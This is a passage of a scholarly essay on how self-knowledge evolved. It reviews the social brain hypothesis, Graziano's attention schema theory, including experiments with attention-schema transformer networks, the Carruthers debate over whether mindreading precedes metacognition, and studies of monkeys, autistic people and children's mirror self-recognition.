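If social life drove the evolution of intelligence, more social species should be more intelligent. Humphrey pointed out in 1976 that nobody could test this properly, because there was no agreed measure of either sociality or intelligence. There also seemed to be exceptions, such as wolves, which are very social but not especially intelligent, and orangutans, which are intelligent but fairly solitary. He wanted a laboratory test of social skill, perhaps one in which an animal interacted with a computer-controlled "social robot" whose behavior kept changing in response to the animal's. Most researchers have tested the idea by measuring brains instead.

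The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He found that those with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, lived in larger groups. Extending the trend to humans gave a group size of about 148, the origin of "Dunbar's number". He took the correlation as support for the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains to manage their relationships.

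Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham challenged this in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They used data on more than 140 species and a better family tree, which matters because closely related species aren't independent evidence. After they allowed for body size and ancestry, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while several measures of social life, including group size, predicted little about brain size. Fruit supplies more energy than leaves, and finding it may take more thought, since it ripens in different places at different times.

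Dunbar and Susanne Shultz answered in the same year that diet limits how large a brain a species can sustain but doesn't explain why it needs a large one. They also objected to measuring the whole brain when the hypothesis was mainly about the neocortex. Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton reanalyzed two large datasets, also in 2017, and found that brain size was linked to diet and the size of an animal's range, with little sign of an effect of group size. However, their results differed between the datasets even when they used the same species and variables. These data favor the ecological explanation, but not strongly enough to rule out the social brain hypothesis.

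We could learn little about self-models from either result. An animal in a larger group could use a great deal of extra brain just to remember who is friendly with whom, without representing itself any better, since a group of 50 contains 1,225 pairs of animals and a group of 150 contains 11,175. A self-model might also need very little brain tissue, so it could evolve without much change in brain size. And even if eating fruit led primates to evolve larger brains, our ancestors could still have used some of the spare capacity to work out what their companions thought of them.

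Dunbar's correlation between brain size and group size also doesn't help us choose between the further steps in Humphrey's and Alexander's accounts. Humphrey's animal looks inward to understand its companions, while Alexander's considers how its companions see it. Either ability would be more useful in a larger and more complicated group, so the correlation fits both accounts equally well.

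## Attention schema theory: one model of attention for oneself and others

Researchers can look for a particular self-model instead of measuring whole brains. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which he calls an "attention schema", and that people use much the same machinery to work out what others are attending to.

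### How the theory works

Graziano defines attention as a competition among signals in the brain. The winning signals grow stronger and have more effect on memory, decisions and movement. When a buyer walks around the seller's car, signals about a patch of rust may win over those about the paintwork and the traffic. A bright color can win because of how it looks (a "bottom-up" influence), and the buyer's plan to check for rust can help signals about rust win (a "top-down" influence). None of this requires a self-model, and even neurons in a crab's eye strengthen signals about the borders between light and dark.

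Attention schema theory ties the self-model to the control of attention. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, compares this to controlling an arm. The brain keeps a constantly updated model of the arm, including its shape and how it will respond to a command, but the model leaves out muscle attachments and the shape of the bones. It can also be wrong, as when an amputee still feels the missing limb. Engineers generally find that a controller works better with a model of what it controls, so Graziano expects the brain to have a model of attention too. It would describe how intense attention is, what might distract it, and how it affects memory. Information about the object being looked at belongs to the visual system.

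Graziano uses the attention schema to explain why people say they are aware of things. The schema leaves out neurons and competing signals, just as the arm schema leaves out bones. He thinks it instead describes something with no physical parts that takes hold of objects and lets a person react to them. People call this awareness. When someone says "I am aware of the apple", the attention schema supplies the "am aware of" part, while other models supply the "I" and the apple.

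Of the four grades of self-representation, the attention schema is closest to self-prediction, because it predicts where attention will go next. It can't explain by itself how someone recognizes that a fact is about her, because another model has to supply the "I". It also contains no information about whether she keeps her promises.

Graziano identifies awareness with this model mainly because awareness usually, but not always, follows attention. People often fail to see obvious things they aren't attending to. Yet a very faint image can attract a person's attention without her being aware of it. We would expect such mismatches if awareness is a model of attention, because models are sometimes wrong.

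### Did the schema begin with other people?

Graziano has given different answers. *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (Graziano and Kastner, 2011) starts with a man, Abel, watching Bill look at a coffee cup. Abel can't observe the signals competing in Bill's brain, so he builds a simpler model in which awareness comes from Bill and is directed at the cup. This helps him predict what Bill will do. Graziano and Kastner then suppose that Abel and Bill are the same man. He looks at the cup, applies his social machinery to himself, and concludes that he is aware of it. They say that the main role of this machinery is to model other people's minds.

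They also discuss the feeling that someone is staring at you from behind. This is the closest their theory comes to metaperception, but it is a very limited kind, because you sense that someone is aware of you without sensing what that person thinks of you.

Three years later, Graziano, in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014), put the steps in a different order. Hydras, simple relatives of jellyfish, apparently can't strengthen selected signals, while crabs, flies and birds can. He infers that this ability evolved between about 550 and 500 million years ago. Birds and mammals both have sophisticated top-down control of attention, and their common ancestor lived about 350 million years ago, so he infers that this control evolved before then. He thinks a model of attention evolved to help control attention, and that animals later adapted the model to understand one another. This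 social use may have expanded with the first primates, about 65 million years ago, but he accepts that it could be much older and that cats, dogs and birds might have it.

These dates are for attention and don't show when any animal began to model its attention, so the order of the last two steps rests mostly on the argument about control.

In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) says he originally proposed the schema to explain how primates control their attention so skillfully, but the five-point summary at the start of the 2011 article doesn't mention control. In the 2011 version, the self-model has a social origin, because people apply machinery for understanding others to themselves, much as Mead thought. In the later version, the self-model comes first, as it does for Humphrey, and a solitary animal could have evolved one if it had to control its attention.

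Other people's summaries often give only the social version. Brain Science Podcast's *Consciousness as Social Perception* starts with the circuits people use to attribute awareness to others, then says they use the same ones for themselves. *Brain-Adjusted Relational Leadership*, an article on management, goes further and attributes to Graziano the view that we have consciousness in order to detect it in others. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, relies on the 2011 article and so describes that version fairly. But none of these summaries suggests the order Graziano gave in 2014.

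Graziano still thinks the schema's social use matters. In *Attributing Awareness to Others*, Graziano (2019) imagines a machine that has to predict what a man will do in a room containing a doughnut, a puddle and a phone. Even if the machine has information about what he wants, what he believes and every action open to him, it also needs information about what he is attending to, because he won't step around a puddle he hasn't noticed. The function claim therefore holds in part on either version, since predicting other people is one of the schema's functions.

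### Evidence from people

People seem to know something about how attention normally moves. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a spotlight move around a picture. In some trials it followed a person's recorded eye movements, and in others it visited the same places in a random order. People could tell the difference more often than chance, without any feedback.

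People's knowledge of attention may not be physically accurate. Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, cite evidence that people behave to a measurable extent as if something flowed out of other people's eyes, even when they deny believing this. That would make sense if the brain's model of attention were a useful simplification.

Christian, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Attention in Self and Others*, tested whether people use the same brain areas to monitor their own attention and someone else's. They scanned 28 people in four conditions. In one, subjects concentrated on their breathing and pressed a button when they noticed that their minds had wandered. In another, they watched a video of an actor doing this and pressed the button when they thought his mind had wandered. In the two control conditions, they counted their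 own breaths or the actor's and pressed the button at every fifth breath. The researchers analyzed brain activity in the three seconds before each press and subtracted the activity during counting from that during monitoring.

Monitoring oneself and monitoring the actor both produced extra activity in part of the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), a region toward the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Both also did so in areas farther forward, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. But the two peaks of activity within the right TPJ were about 8 millimeters apart. Christian and colleagues say this could be noise, or people could use slightly different parts of the region to monitor themselves and others.

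The counting task controlled well for breathing and button-pressing, but it gave subjects a definite rule for when to press, whereas in both monitoring conditions they had to decide whether something had gone wrong. The overlap might reflect that kind of decision rather than a model of attention. Geng and Vossel (2013), in *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control*, argue that "contextual updating" describes what the TPJ does in many tasks. Realizing that your own mind has wandered, or that an actor's has, might count as such an update.

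Researchers also disagree about how much of the TPJ is shared between attention and thinking about other minds. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, suspected that an earlier finding of overlap came from blurry images. Using higher resolution, they found separate regions for thinking about other minds and for shifting attention to something unexpected. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, found that one part of the right TPJ was active in all five of their tasks, while other parts specialized in shifting attention, detecting unusual targets or attributing beliefs.

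*Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* (Guterstam, Bio and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether the brain represents attention itself. Subjects read stories in which they or someone else either chose to attend to an object or had their attention caught by it. The researchers could tell from activity in the left TPJ which kind of attention a story described and whether it was about the subject or someone else. So this region seems to carry information about attention beyond where someone is looking, but its activity differs between self and other.

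Graziano's 2014 article adds evidence from brain damage. Injuries to the TPJ can cause severe neglect, in which patients lose awareness of things on one side. He suggests that people need this region to attribute awareness both to others and to themselves. Neglect alone doesn't establish this, since the injury might only disrupt attention. If he is right, patients with neglect should also have trouble judging what other people are aware of.

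Even complete overlap wouldn't show which use came first. We would expect the same overlap whether people began by modeling others' attention and then applied that model to themselves, or began with their own attention and extended the model to others.

### Networks that model their own attention

Researchers can add an attention schema to an artificial neural network and see what changes, which they can't do with a person. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes an early test by Wilterson and Graziano, in which an agent controlled its visual attention better with a schema than without one and got worse when they removed it. Liu and colleagues later found that groups of networks coordinated better if they had learned to predict their own attention.

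Farrell and colleagues examined the social effects in more detail using transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. A transformer calculates attention scores that determine how much each part of its input influences the processing of the other parts. The networks learned to sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks.

Some networks had an extra module that served as an attention schema. It predicted the network's final pattern of attention and edited that pattern by setting some scores to zero. Training gave a weight of 0.95 to sorting pictures correctly and 0.05 to predicting attention. The control networks had ordinary attention and no such module.

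The researchers then recorded attention patterns from one set of networks, the "senders", and shuffled half of them. Other networks, the "receivers", had to learn to tell which patterns had been shuffled. The receivers had already learned to sort pictures. The researchers froze all but their last few layers, trained them on 1,314 patterns and tested them on 146 new ones. Each figure below is an average of 27 measurements, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

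| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with schema** | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| **Sender without schema** | 54.58% | 52.78% |

Giving a schema to the network doing the judging (the receiver) raised its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the network being judged (the sender) also had one. When the sender had no schema, the gain was only 1.8 points, about the size of its standard error, so there may be no real effect. The sender's schema had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 18 to 26 points. It accounted for 57% of the variation after setting aside the other effects (a partial eta-squared of 0.57), compared with 9% for the receiver's.

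Farrell and colleagues think that a network trained to predict itself becomes simpler and more regular, which makes it easier for others to read. They cite a study by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks that learned to predict their own internal activity became simpler in this way. But Farrell and colleagues' own result could also have arisen because the schema module set some attention scores to zero, and shuffling may be easier to detect in a sparse pattern than in a dense one. The control networks lacked both the self-prediction and the zeroing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better control would keep the zeroing and drop the reward for self-prediction.

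A second experiment tested whether the module helped only by making the networks more complex. Networks with and without it learned a new picture-sorting task about equally well. This suggests that the benefit was specific to judging attention, but the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed.

In the third experiment, pairs of networks colored a picture together. On each turn, each network chose some pixels without knowing what its partner would choose. Their shared reward was 0.5*n* / (1 + 1.7*m*), where *n* is the number of newly colored pixels and *m* is the number that both chose. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs earned 1.91, and pairs without schemas earned 1.76. Pairs with two schemas thus earned 16% more than pairs with none, although their choices overlapped only about 6% less.

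In the mixed pairs, the network with a schema colored few pixels, while its partner colored more and more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema made the first network easier to predict. That may be right, but a network that colors few pixels also leaves more room for its partner, which could learn to use that room without predicting anything.

If their interpretation holds up, it adds a new reason why social life would favor self-models. Humphrey and Alexander thought that self-awareness helps an animal predict others or see how it looks to them. Farrell and colleagues speculate that a self-model may be useful mainly because it makes its owner easier to predict, which they note helps in cooperation and probably hurts in competition. The seller's unenforced promise shows both effects. If the buyer goes from guessing at random to judging the seller correctly 90% of the time, the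 promise becomes worth 600 more to a seller who will keep it and 800 less to one who will break it. A seller who plans to cheat would be better off with the self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers describe than with a self-model that made her easier to predict.

More recent work has mostly proposed designs and tests. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) introduces another transformer architecture inspired by the theory. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), say that attention schemas have consistently improved cooperation between artificial agents. This is too strong, because two of the four studies they cite only tested whether an agent controlled its own attention better. Their proposed test is more useful. Researchers would search a large AI model for something that appears to represent its attention,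 alter it, and check whether this changes both what the AI prioritizes and what it reports about itself. If only the reports changed, they probably wouldn't come from an internal model that helps control attention.

### The main objections

One objection is that a brain could control attention without modeling it, using simple rules such as attending to whatever has just moved. Graziano replies with an argument from control theory, citing the 1970 paper behind the Good Regulator theorem. But that theorem is about a controller being a model, which doesn't show that the brain contains a model its language systems can read, as Graziano's argument requires. For example, a thermostat's states might correspond to a room's temperature even though the thermostat contains no description of the room.

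Graziano's better reply is empirical. If awareness is the model that helps control attention, people should control their attention less well when they attend to something without being aware of it. He cites experiments by his own group as evidence that the brain has such a model, and Wilterson and Graziano's agent shows that such a model can help control attention. But it doesn't always help noticeably. In Farrell and colleagues' first experiment, networks with an attention schema were no better at sorting pictures than networks without one, though the experiment's low statistical power makes this weak evidence against him.

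Several commentators ask why the brain would model attention in particular, when consciousness involves so much else. Graziano replies that being aware of a hamburger and being aware of a memory differ in content but share the same "am aware of". This explains why he focuses on attention, but it also limits the theory, because someone's knowledge that she is impatient or bad with money must come from something other than a model of attention.

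Philosophers more often object that Graziano explains why people *say* they have experiences but leaves out the experiences themselves. He largely accepts this description. He writes that the theory doesn't explain how a brain produces a nonphysical experience, because he thinks our belief that we have one comes from a simplified model. He argues that nobody can claim to have an experience unless their brain contains information to that effect, that this information may be inaccurate, and that it is circular to insist you know you have the experience because you can feel it. But he prefers to call awareness a "caricature" rather than an illusion, since the attention it represents is real.

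This shows only that our reports could be mistaken about what experience is like, and it won't persuade someone who thinks experience is more certain than any theory of the brain. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) raises a narrower problem. Even if a model of attention helps control attention, we need a further argument to show that the information in it produces everything a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain.

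Graziano could be wrong about consciousness and still be right that the brain models its own attention, but the dispute matters more for interpreting what a machine says about itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that an AI system with attention and a model of that attention might be conscious under his theory. If it said it had a mind focused on your words, it would be reporting what its model contained, as people do. Someone who accepts the philosophers' objection could agree that the report came from a real self-model and still doubt that the system felt anything.

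## Which comes first, knowing other minds or knowing one's own

Mead thought that people come to know themselves through others, Humphrey thought the reverse, and Graziano has given both answers about attention. The philosopher Peter Carruthers tried to make the dispute one that evidence could settle. In *How We Know Our Own Minds* (2009), he compares four models of how mindreading relates to metacognition, which means representing or monitoring one's own mental states.

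### Four models

In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue that people use independent mechanisms to detect their own beliefs and to work out what others believe. They think a simple monitoring mechanism takes a belief, such as "the gearbox is sound", and produces a belief about oneself, "I believe that the gearbox is sound", without needing the evidence about behavior that people use to work out what others believe.

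Alternatively, one mechanism could have two modes of access. The woman selling her car would use the same concepts to think about her own worries and the buyer's, but detect hers directly and infer his from what he says and does. Most people probably assume something like this, though it has no prominent defender.

Others think metacognition comes first. According to Alvin Goldman's simulation theory, set out in *Simulating Minds* (2006), the seller predicts the buyer by pretending to have his beliefs and desires, letting her own mind respond to them, and attributing the result to him. If the result is a worry, she has to recognize it as one before she can attribute it to him. Humphrey's jealous woman understands her sister in the same way.

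In the remaining model, mindreading comes first. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks children build a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves as well as to others. In experiments she and Janet Astington published in 1988, children opened a candy box and found pencils inside. Many three-year-olds then said they had expected pencils all along, and they also tended to say another child would expect pencils. If they could look up their own beliefs directly, the question about themselves should have been easier. But they had to remember a belief they had just given up, which is harder than reporting a current one.

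The models disagree about which ability a person could lose while keeping the other.

| Model | Lose mindreading, keep self-knowledge? | Lose self-knowledge, keep mindreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
| One mechanism, two modes of access | Not if the shared mechanism fails | Yes, if direct access fails |
| Metacognition first | Yes | No |
| Mindreading first | No | Only by losing evidence about oneself |

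### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers defends the mindreading-first view at book length in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that humans evolved a faculty for reading other people from sensory evidence such as faces, voices and movements, and then turned it on themselves. When people use it on themselves, it also receives their bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, which Carruthers accepts they are aware of directly. But he thinks it never receives their beliefs, decisions or intentions, so it has to infer them. It does this so quickly, and so far outside awareness, that people think they are observing their own minds.

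Suppose the seller wonders whether she really means to pay for repairs. She thinks the words "of course I'll pay", feels pleased with herself, and concludes that she intends to pay. But thinking those words isn't the same as intending to pay, any more than saying them aloud would be. She may only be rehearsing what she will tell the buyer.

If Carruthers is right, the seller can predict her own conduct better than the buyer can because she has more evidence, not because she has a different kind of access to her intentions. An old friend who had watched her break similar promises might predict her conduct better than she could.

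### The case for starting with oneself

The psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees about ten days with a mirror, then anesthetized them and dabbed dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke and saw their reflections, the chimpanzees touched the marks, but monkeys didn't. Gallup published this in 1970 and later argued that an animal able to think about itself can use its own experience to infer what others are experiencing. If he is right, species that fail the mirror test shouldn't be able to attribute mental states to others.

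Rhesus monkeys are a problem for Gallup's hypothesis. They usually fail the mirror test, but Jonathan Flombaum and Laurie Santos found in 2005 that they prefer to steal grapes from a person who can't see them. This isn't conclusive, because the monkeys could be following a rule about which way eyes point. Gallup's argument also has a gap, because a chimpanzee can match a reflection to its own body without representing any of its own beliefs or wants.

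*Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) makes a more direct argument in reply to Carruthers. Couchman and colleagues grant that a human child might learn about herself from others. Her mother says "Johnny wants a cookie" as Johnny reaches for the jar, and when the girl next reaches for it, she applies the phrase to herself. But this works only because her mother already has the concept. The first animal to read minds had nobody to teach it. Couchman and colleagues ask how it could have attributed wanting to another animal, or why it would have bothered, if it didn't know that it had ever wanted anything itself. They think the concept must have been applied to oneself before it was applied to others. "We first knew what it was like to know", they write, and then assumed that others were having a similar experience.

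This argument is weaker than it looks, because people often posit things they have never observed to explain what they do observe, as physicists did with electrons. An animal could similarly benefit from tracking a hidden state in its rival that hunger and the sight of food tend to produce and that makes the rival reach for the food. It wouldn't need to know what being in that state is like. Couchman and colleagues could answer that this animal is only tracking causes, not attributing a mental state. But then they need to say what attributing a want adds, and why natural selection would have favored it.

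### Being wrong about one's own reasons

If people learn their own attitudes by interpretation, they should sometimes misinterpret themselves without noticing. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passersby which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behavior often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. Both groups seemed to rely on the same everyday theory of why people do things.

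But this is weak evidence against Nichols, Stich and Goldman. They claim that people can detect their own mental states, not the causes of those states. The passersby were right about which pair of stockings they preferred, even though they were wrong about why.

Carruthers therefore puts more weight on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues flashed the word "walk" so that only a patient's right hemisphere received it. The patient got up and started walking. When they asked him why, he said he was going to get a Coke. He seemed sincere, and he was reporting a current intention, not explaining a past choice.

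One reply is that the patient's left hemisphere may have formed an intention to get a Coke once he was on his feet, in which case his report was true. Another is that people may interpret themselves when they lack information and detect their attitudes directly the rest of the time. Carruthers objects to this mixed view that its defenders must explain why interpretation and direct detection feel exactly alike. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't refute the view. False memories often feel just like real ones, and that doesn't show that all memories are false.

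### Autism and schizophrenia

Nichols, Stich and Goldman have all cited autism as a case in which mindreading is impaired but self-knowledge is intact. Much of their evidence came from a 1994 study by Russell Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith, in which three adults with Asperger syndrome carried a beeper and described what was in their minds when it sounded. They did this well, but they mostly described visual images, and Carruthers agrees that people can observe those directly. Three people are also too few to establish much.

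Schizophrenia is supposed to show the opposite pattern. Some patients feel that other people are moving their limbs or putting thoughts into their heads. Nichols and Stich argue that such patients can still read other minds, so only their monitoring mechanism can have failed. Carruthers replies that the patients know what they are thinking and how they are moving, but lack the sense of having produced those thoughts and movements. A fault in how the brain predicts the results of its own commands could explain this.

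More recent studies of autism have used larger samples and measured metacognition more carefully, but they disagree. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each trial, the subjects chose the lighter or more densely dotted of two patches and then said whether they were confident. The autistic group's confidence matched their accuracy less closely. But *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) found that autistic adults judged their own performance as accurately as matched controls, though more slowly. In the same paper, students and members of the public with more autistic traits were less accurate in these judgements. One guess is that autistic people catch up by adulthood using a slower method.

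Even a consistent metacognitive deficit in autism wouldn't settle which comes first. Nicholson and colleagues, who include Carruthers himself, acknowledge that a damaged metacognitive system could be impairing autistic people's mindreading. As far as they know, nobody has proposed this, but their experiments don't rule it out.

### When a monkey isn't sure

If some animals can monitor their own minds but can't read others', mindreading can't have come first. In a typical test of self-monitoring, a monkey judges whether a pattern is sparse or dense and can press a third key to skip the trial. Rhesus monkeys skip mainly the hard trials, as if they knew they were unsure.

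Carruthers thinks the monkey doesn't need to represent its own uncertainty. If its urges to answer "sparse" and "dense" are almost equally strong, neither may be stronger than its urge to skip. Couchman and colleagues agree that this explains some of the early results. But in a 2006 experiment by J. David Smith, who co-wrote their commentary, monkeys received feedback only after several trials and out of order, so they couldn't learn which patterns brought few rewards. They still skipped the patterns they found difficult.

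Couchman and colleagues also compare species. Capuchin monkeys readily learned to press a third key for patterns of middling density, but almost never pressed it when it meant "skip". Pigeons don't seem to skip either. If skipping needed only simple learned urges, both species should have managed it. However, Michael Beran, Bonnie Perdue and Smith reported in 2014 that some capuchins do skip when a task offers six choices instead of two, which makes a guess much less likely to succeed. So the earlier capuchins may just have been willing to gamble.

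Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "metacognition". Carruthers concedes that some animals have a gatekeeping mechanism that stops them from acting when competing plans are close in strength and sends them to look for more information. Couchman and colleagues call this metacognition because it assesses the output of other mental processes. Carruthers reserves the term for representing a mental state as a mental state. A mechanism that regulates an animal's decisions without representing its mental states would meet only the first definition. It is useful for controlling behavior, but an animal with only this mechanism couldn't attribute uncertainty to anyone, including itself.

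Nicholson and colleagues tested the point on people. Besides the confidence task, their subjects did a gambling task modeled on one for monkeys. After choosing a patch, they picked one of two shapes. One shape won 30 points if the choice was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, and the other won or lost 10. In the confidence task, subjects won or lost 30 points if they answered "yes" and 10 if they answered "no". Autistic subjects did about as well as the others at gambling, and skill at gambling did not predict skill at judging confidence. Nicholson and colleagues suggest that an easy choice simply feels good, and that people who feel good take more risks.

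However, the payoffs make the gambling task an odd measure. If someone's chance of being right is *p*, the risky shape is worth 60*p* − 30 points on average and the safe one 20*p* − 10. The risky shape is better whenever *p* is above 0.5, and even a guesser is right half the time. Someone who only wanted points would therefore have no reason to choose the safe shape, however well she knew her own mind. Choices in this task must partly reflect how much people dislike losing. This fits the explanation in terms of feelings, but it makes the task a poor test of what monkeys could do with better incentives.

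### Doing both at once

Another way to test for shared machinery is to overload it by giving people two tasks at once. Nicholson and colleagues had 160 students do the confidence task or the gambling task, either alone or while listening to short phrases and choosing the word that best described the speaker's state of mind. They later recruited two groups of 31 who did the confidence task while judging whether the speaker was male or female. One group heard the same phrases, and the other heard sentences with the words in reverse order, spoken in a neutral voice. The figures below measure how well people's confidence, or their bets, distinguished right answers from wrong ones (meta-*d*′).

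| Second task | Confidence task | Gambling task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| Judging the speaker's state of mind | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| Judging the speaker's sex, normal phrases | 1.14 | Not tested |
| Judging the speaker's sex, reversed sentences | 1.43 | Not tested |

Mindreading disrupted confidence judgments and barely affected gambling, as Carruthers would expect. But judging the sex of someone speaking normally lowered the confidence score by almost exactly as much. The difference appears only when Nicholson and colleagues divide each person's score by a measure of how well they could tell the patches apart. Even then, the evidence for a difference from normal phrases is weak. The Bayes factor is 1.41, meaning the data are only 1.41 times as likely if there is a real difference as if there is none. The evidence for a difference from reversed sentences is stronger, with a Bayes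 factor of 3.81. People may read a speaker's feelings automatically, which would explain the pattern, or judging feelings may just take more attention. Nicholson and colleagues accept that they can't rule out the second possibility.

They also say that the overload result, taken on its own, is consistent with metacognition coming first. If people use their own minds to read others, reading a speaker's feelings would occupy the processes they use to judge their own confidence.

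Brain stimulation has given less support to the idea that knowing one's own mind and knowing other minds share a mechanism. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, passed a weak current through the scalps of 35 people to excite a region that earlier scans had linked to both abilities. The current made people slightly less confident in their judgments about dots, but no better or worse at knowing when they were right. It had no detectable effect on how they answered questions about where a character named Jill wrongly thought a ball was. But the Jill task wasn't very sensitive. Even ignoring the current, the extra time people needed to take her mistaken perspective fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

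*Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* reports a similar result for a region farther forward, and only weak overlap between the brain networks active in the two kinds of task. By contrast, Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, found that some regions involved in judging one's own uncertainty are also active when people estimate someone else's. They take this as support for simulation theory, although another region central to judging one's own uncertainty was not active in that task.

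None of this rules out Carruthers's view. He expects the same faculty to receive different inputs in the two cases, and a judgment about dots draws on different information from a story about Jill. But if shared brain activity supports his theory and separate activity can be attributed to different inputs, brain scans can't do much to test it. The behavioral evidence suggests a modest link between knowing one's own mind and knowing other people's, but it does little to show which comes first.

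### Learning metacognition from others

The four models mostly concern what machinery people have, while *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), by Cecilia Heyes, Dan Bang and colleagues, asks where the skill comes from. It distinguishes simple monitoring, which many animals may inherit, from explicit metacognition, in which people are aware of how confident they are and can tell others. It proposes that people learn the explicit kind from one another, much as they learn to read. A parent who says "you don't sound very sure" teaches a child which feelings count as doubt and how to talk about them. *The future of metacognition research* notes that children begin to rate their own confidence at four or five, about the same age as they pass tests of mindreading. Children therefore have several years in which to be taught, but their brains are also developing during that time.

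Heyes and colleagues think people need this skill to work together. When two people disagree, they can do better than taking turns if each can say how sure she is. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues tested this in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), in which pairs of people looked for a faint target and discussed their disagreements. In Bahrami's model, if the two have sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂ and each communicates her confidence accurately, the pair's sensitivity is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. Two equally good observers together do about 41% better than either alone. But if one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member would alone, because the weaker one's confidence misleads them both. The results fitted this pattern.

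Being able to report one's own uncertainty is useful, but that doesn't show that people first acquired the ability for this reason, or that they learned it. Teaching could refine a skill that children would develop anyway. The evidence for learning would be stronger if societies that teach people to talk about confidence in different ways also differed in how accurately their members judge their own confidence.

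In Carruthers's account, people interpret themselves with a faculty that evolved to predict others, whereas Heyes and colleagues propose that people learn to describe their minds so that others can decide how far to rely on them. This proposal is closer to Farrell and colleagues' suggestion that a self-model makes its owner easier to predict. It also partly resembles Mead's account, except that the child learns a skill from others rather than acquiring a whole self from them.

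### Predicting others without being judged by them

Even if Carruthers is right about the order, it wouldn't follow that people came to know themselves because others were modeling them. Mindreading is also useful for predicting animals that aren't thinking about you. A monkey that can tell that a rival hasn't noticed a grape can take it, whatever the rival thinks of the monkey. Natural selection could have produced an excellent mindreading faculty from problems like this one, and people could have applied it to themselves later for reasons unrelated to how others saw them, or for no reason.

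*Mentalizing During Social Interaction*, which describes a new questionnaire, distinguishes three related abilities that researchers can measure separately: thinking about others' minds, thinking about one's own mind, and thinking about how others read one's mind. Carruthers's argument connects the first two. Alexander's view that self-awareness evolved so that people could see themselves as others do depends on the third.

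One could try to join the two theories. To think that the buyer suspects her of intending to cheat him, the seller has to apply the concept of an intention to herself. Perhaps our ancestors first turned their mindreading on themselves when guessing what others thought of them. But the seller can understand what the buyer suspects and still not know whether he is right. To find out, she has to consult her own feelings, inner speech and past conduct, and his suspicion is at most one more piece of evidence.

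The opposite order would not count against a social origin either, since Humphrey's original theory combines that order with one. Showing that being modeled was the pressure would require something like a comparison between species that read minds equally well but differ in how much an animal's fortunes depend on what others think of it. Finding more developed self-knowledge where reputation matters more would favor Alexander. This comparison would be hard, since humans may be the only species with much of either.

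## When children notice that others are judging them

Comparing species may not settle whether other people's opinions push an animal toward self-knowledge, but psychologists can also study whether children recognize themselves before they care what others think of them. Both develop within a few years. If children reliably recognize themselves first, other people's judgments can't be the source of that early self-knowledge. If they care about those judgments first, or the two develop together, Cooley and Mead's view looks more plausible.

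### Lewis: self-recognition before embarrassment

The standard measure of self-recognition is the mirror test, which Gallup devised for chimpanzees and Beulah Amsterdam independently devised for infants. In the infant version, an adult secretly puts a spot of rouge on a child's nose, and the child passes if she touches her nose when she sees her reflection. Most Western children start to pass between 18 and 24 months. Bard, Todd and colleagues point out in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that researchers who study children and those who study animals have made different assumptions about the test ever since it was devised.

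The psychologist Michael Lewis thinks a child who passes has acquired an idea of "me", which she needs before she can be embarrassed. Lewis, Sullivan and colleagues (1989), in *Self development and self-conscious emotions*, used the test to identify which children recognized themselves. They tested 27 children aged 9 to 24 months, then another 44 who were all 22 months old. Some situations were meant to frighten the children, and others, such as hearing lavish compliments, were meant to embarrass them. According to Penn State's *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, the children who recognized themselves showed embarrassment and the others didn't. Fear wasn't linked to self-recognition. Age can't explain the link between embarrassment and self-recognition among the 44 children, since they were all the same age.

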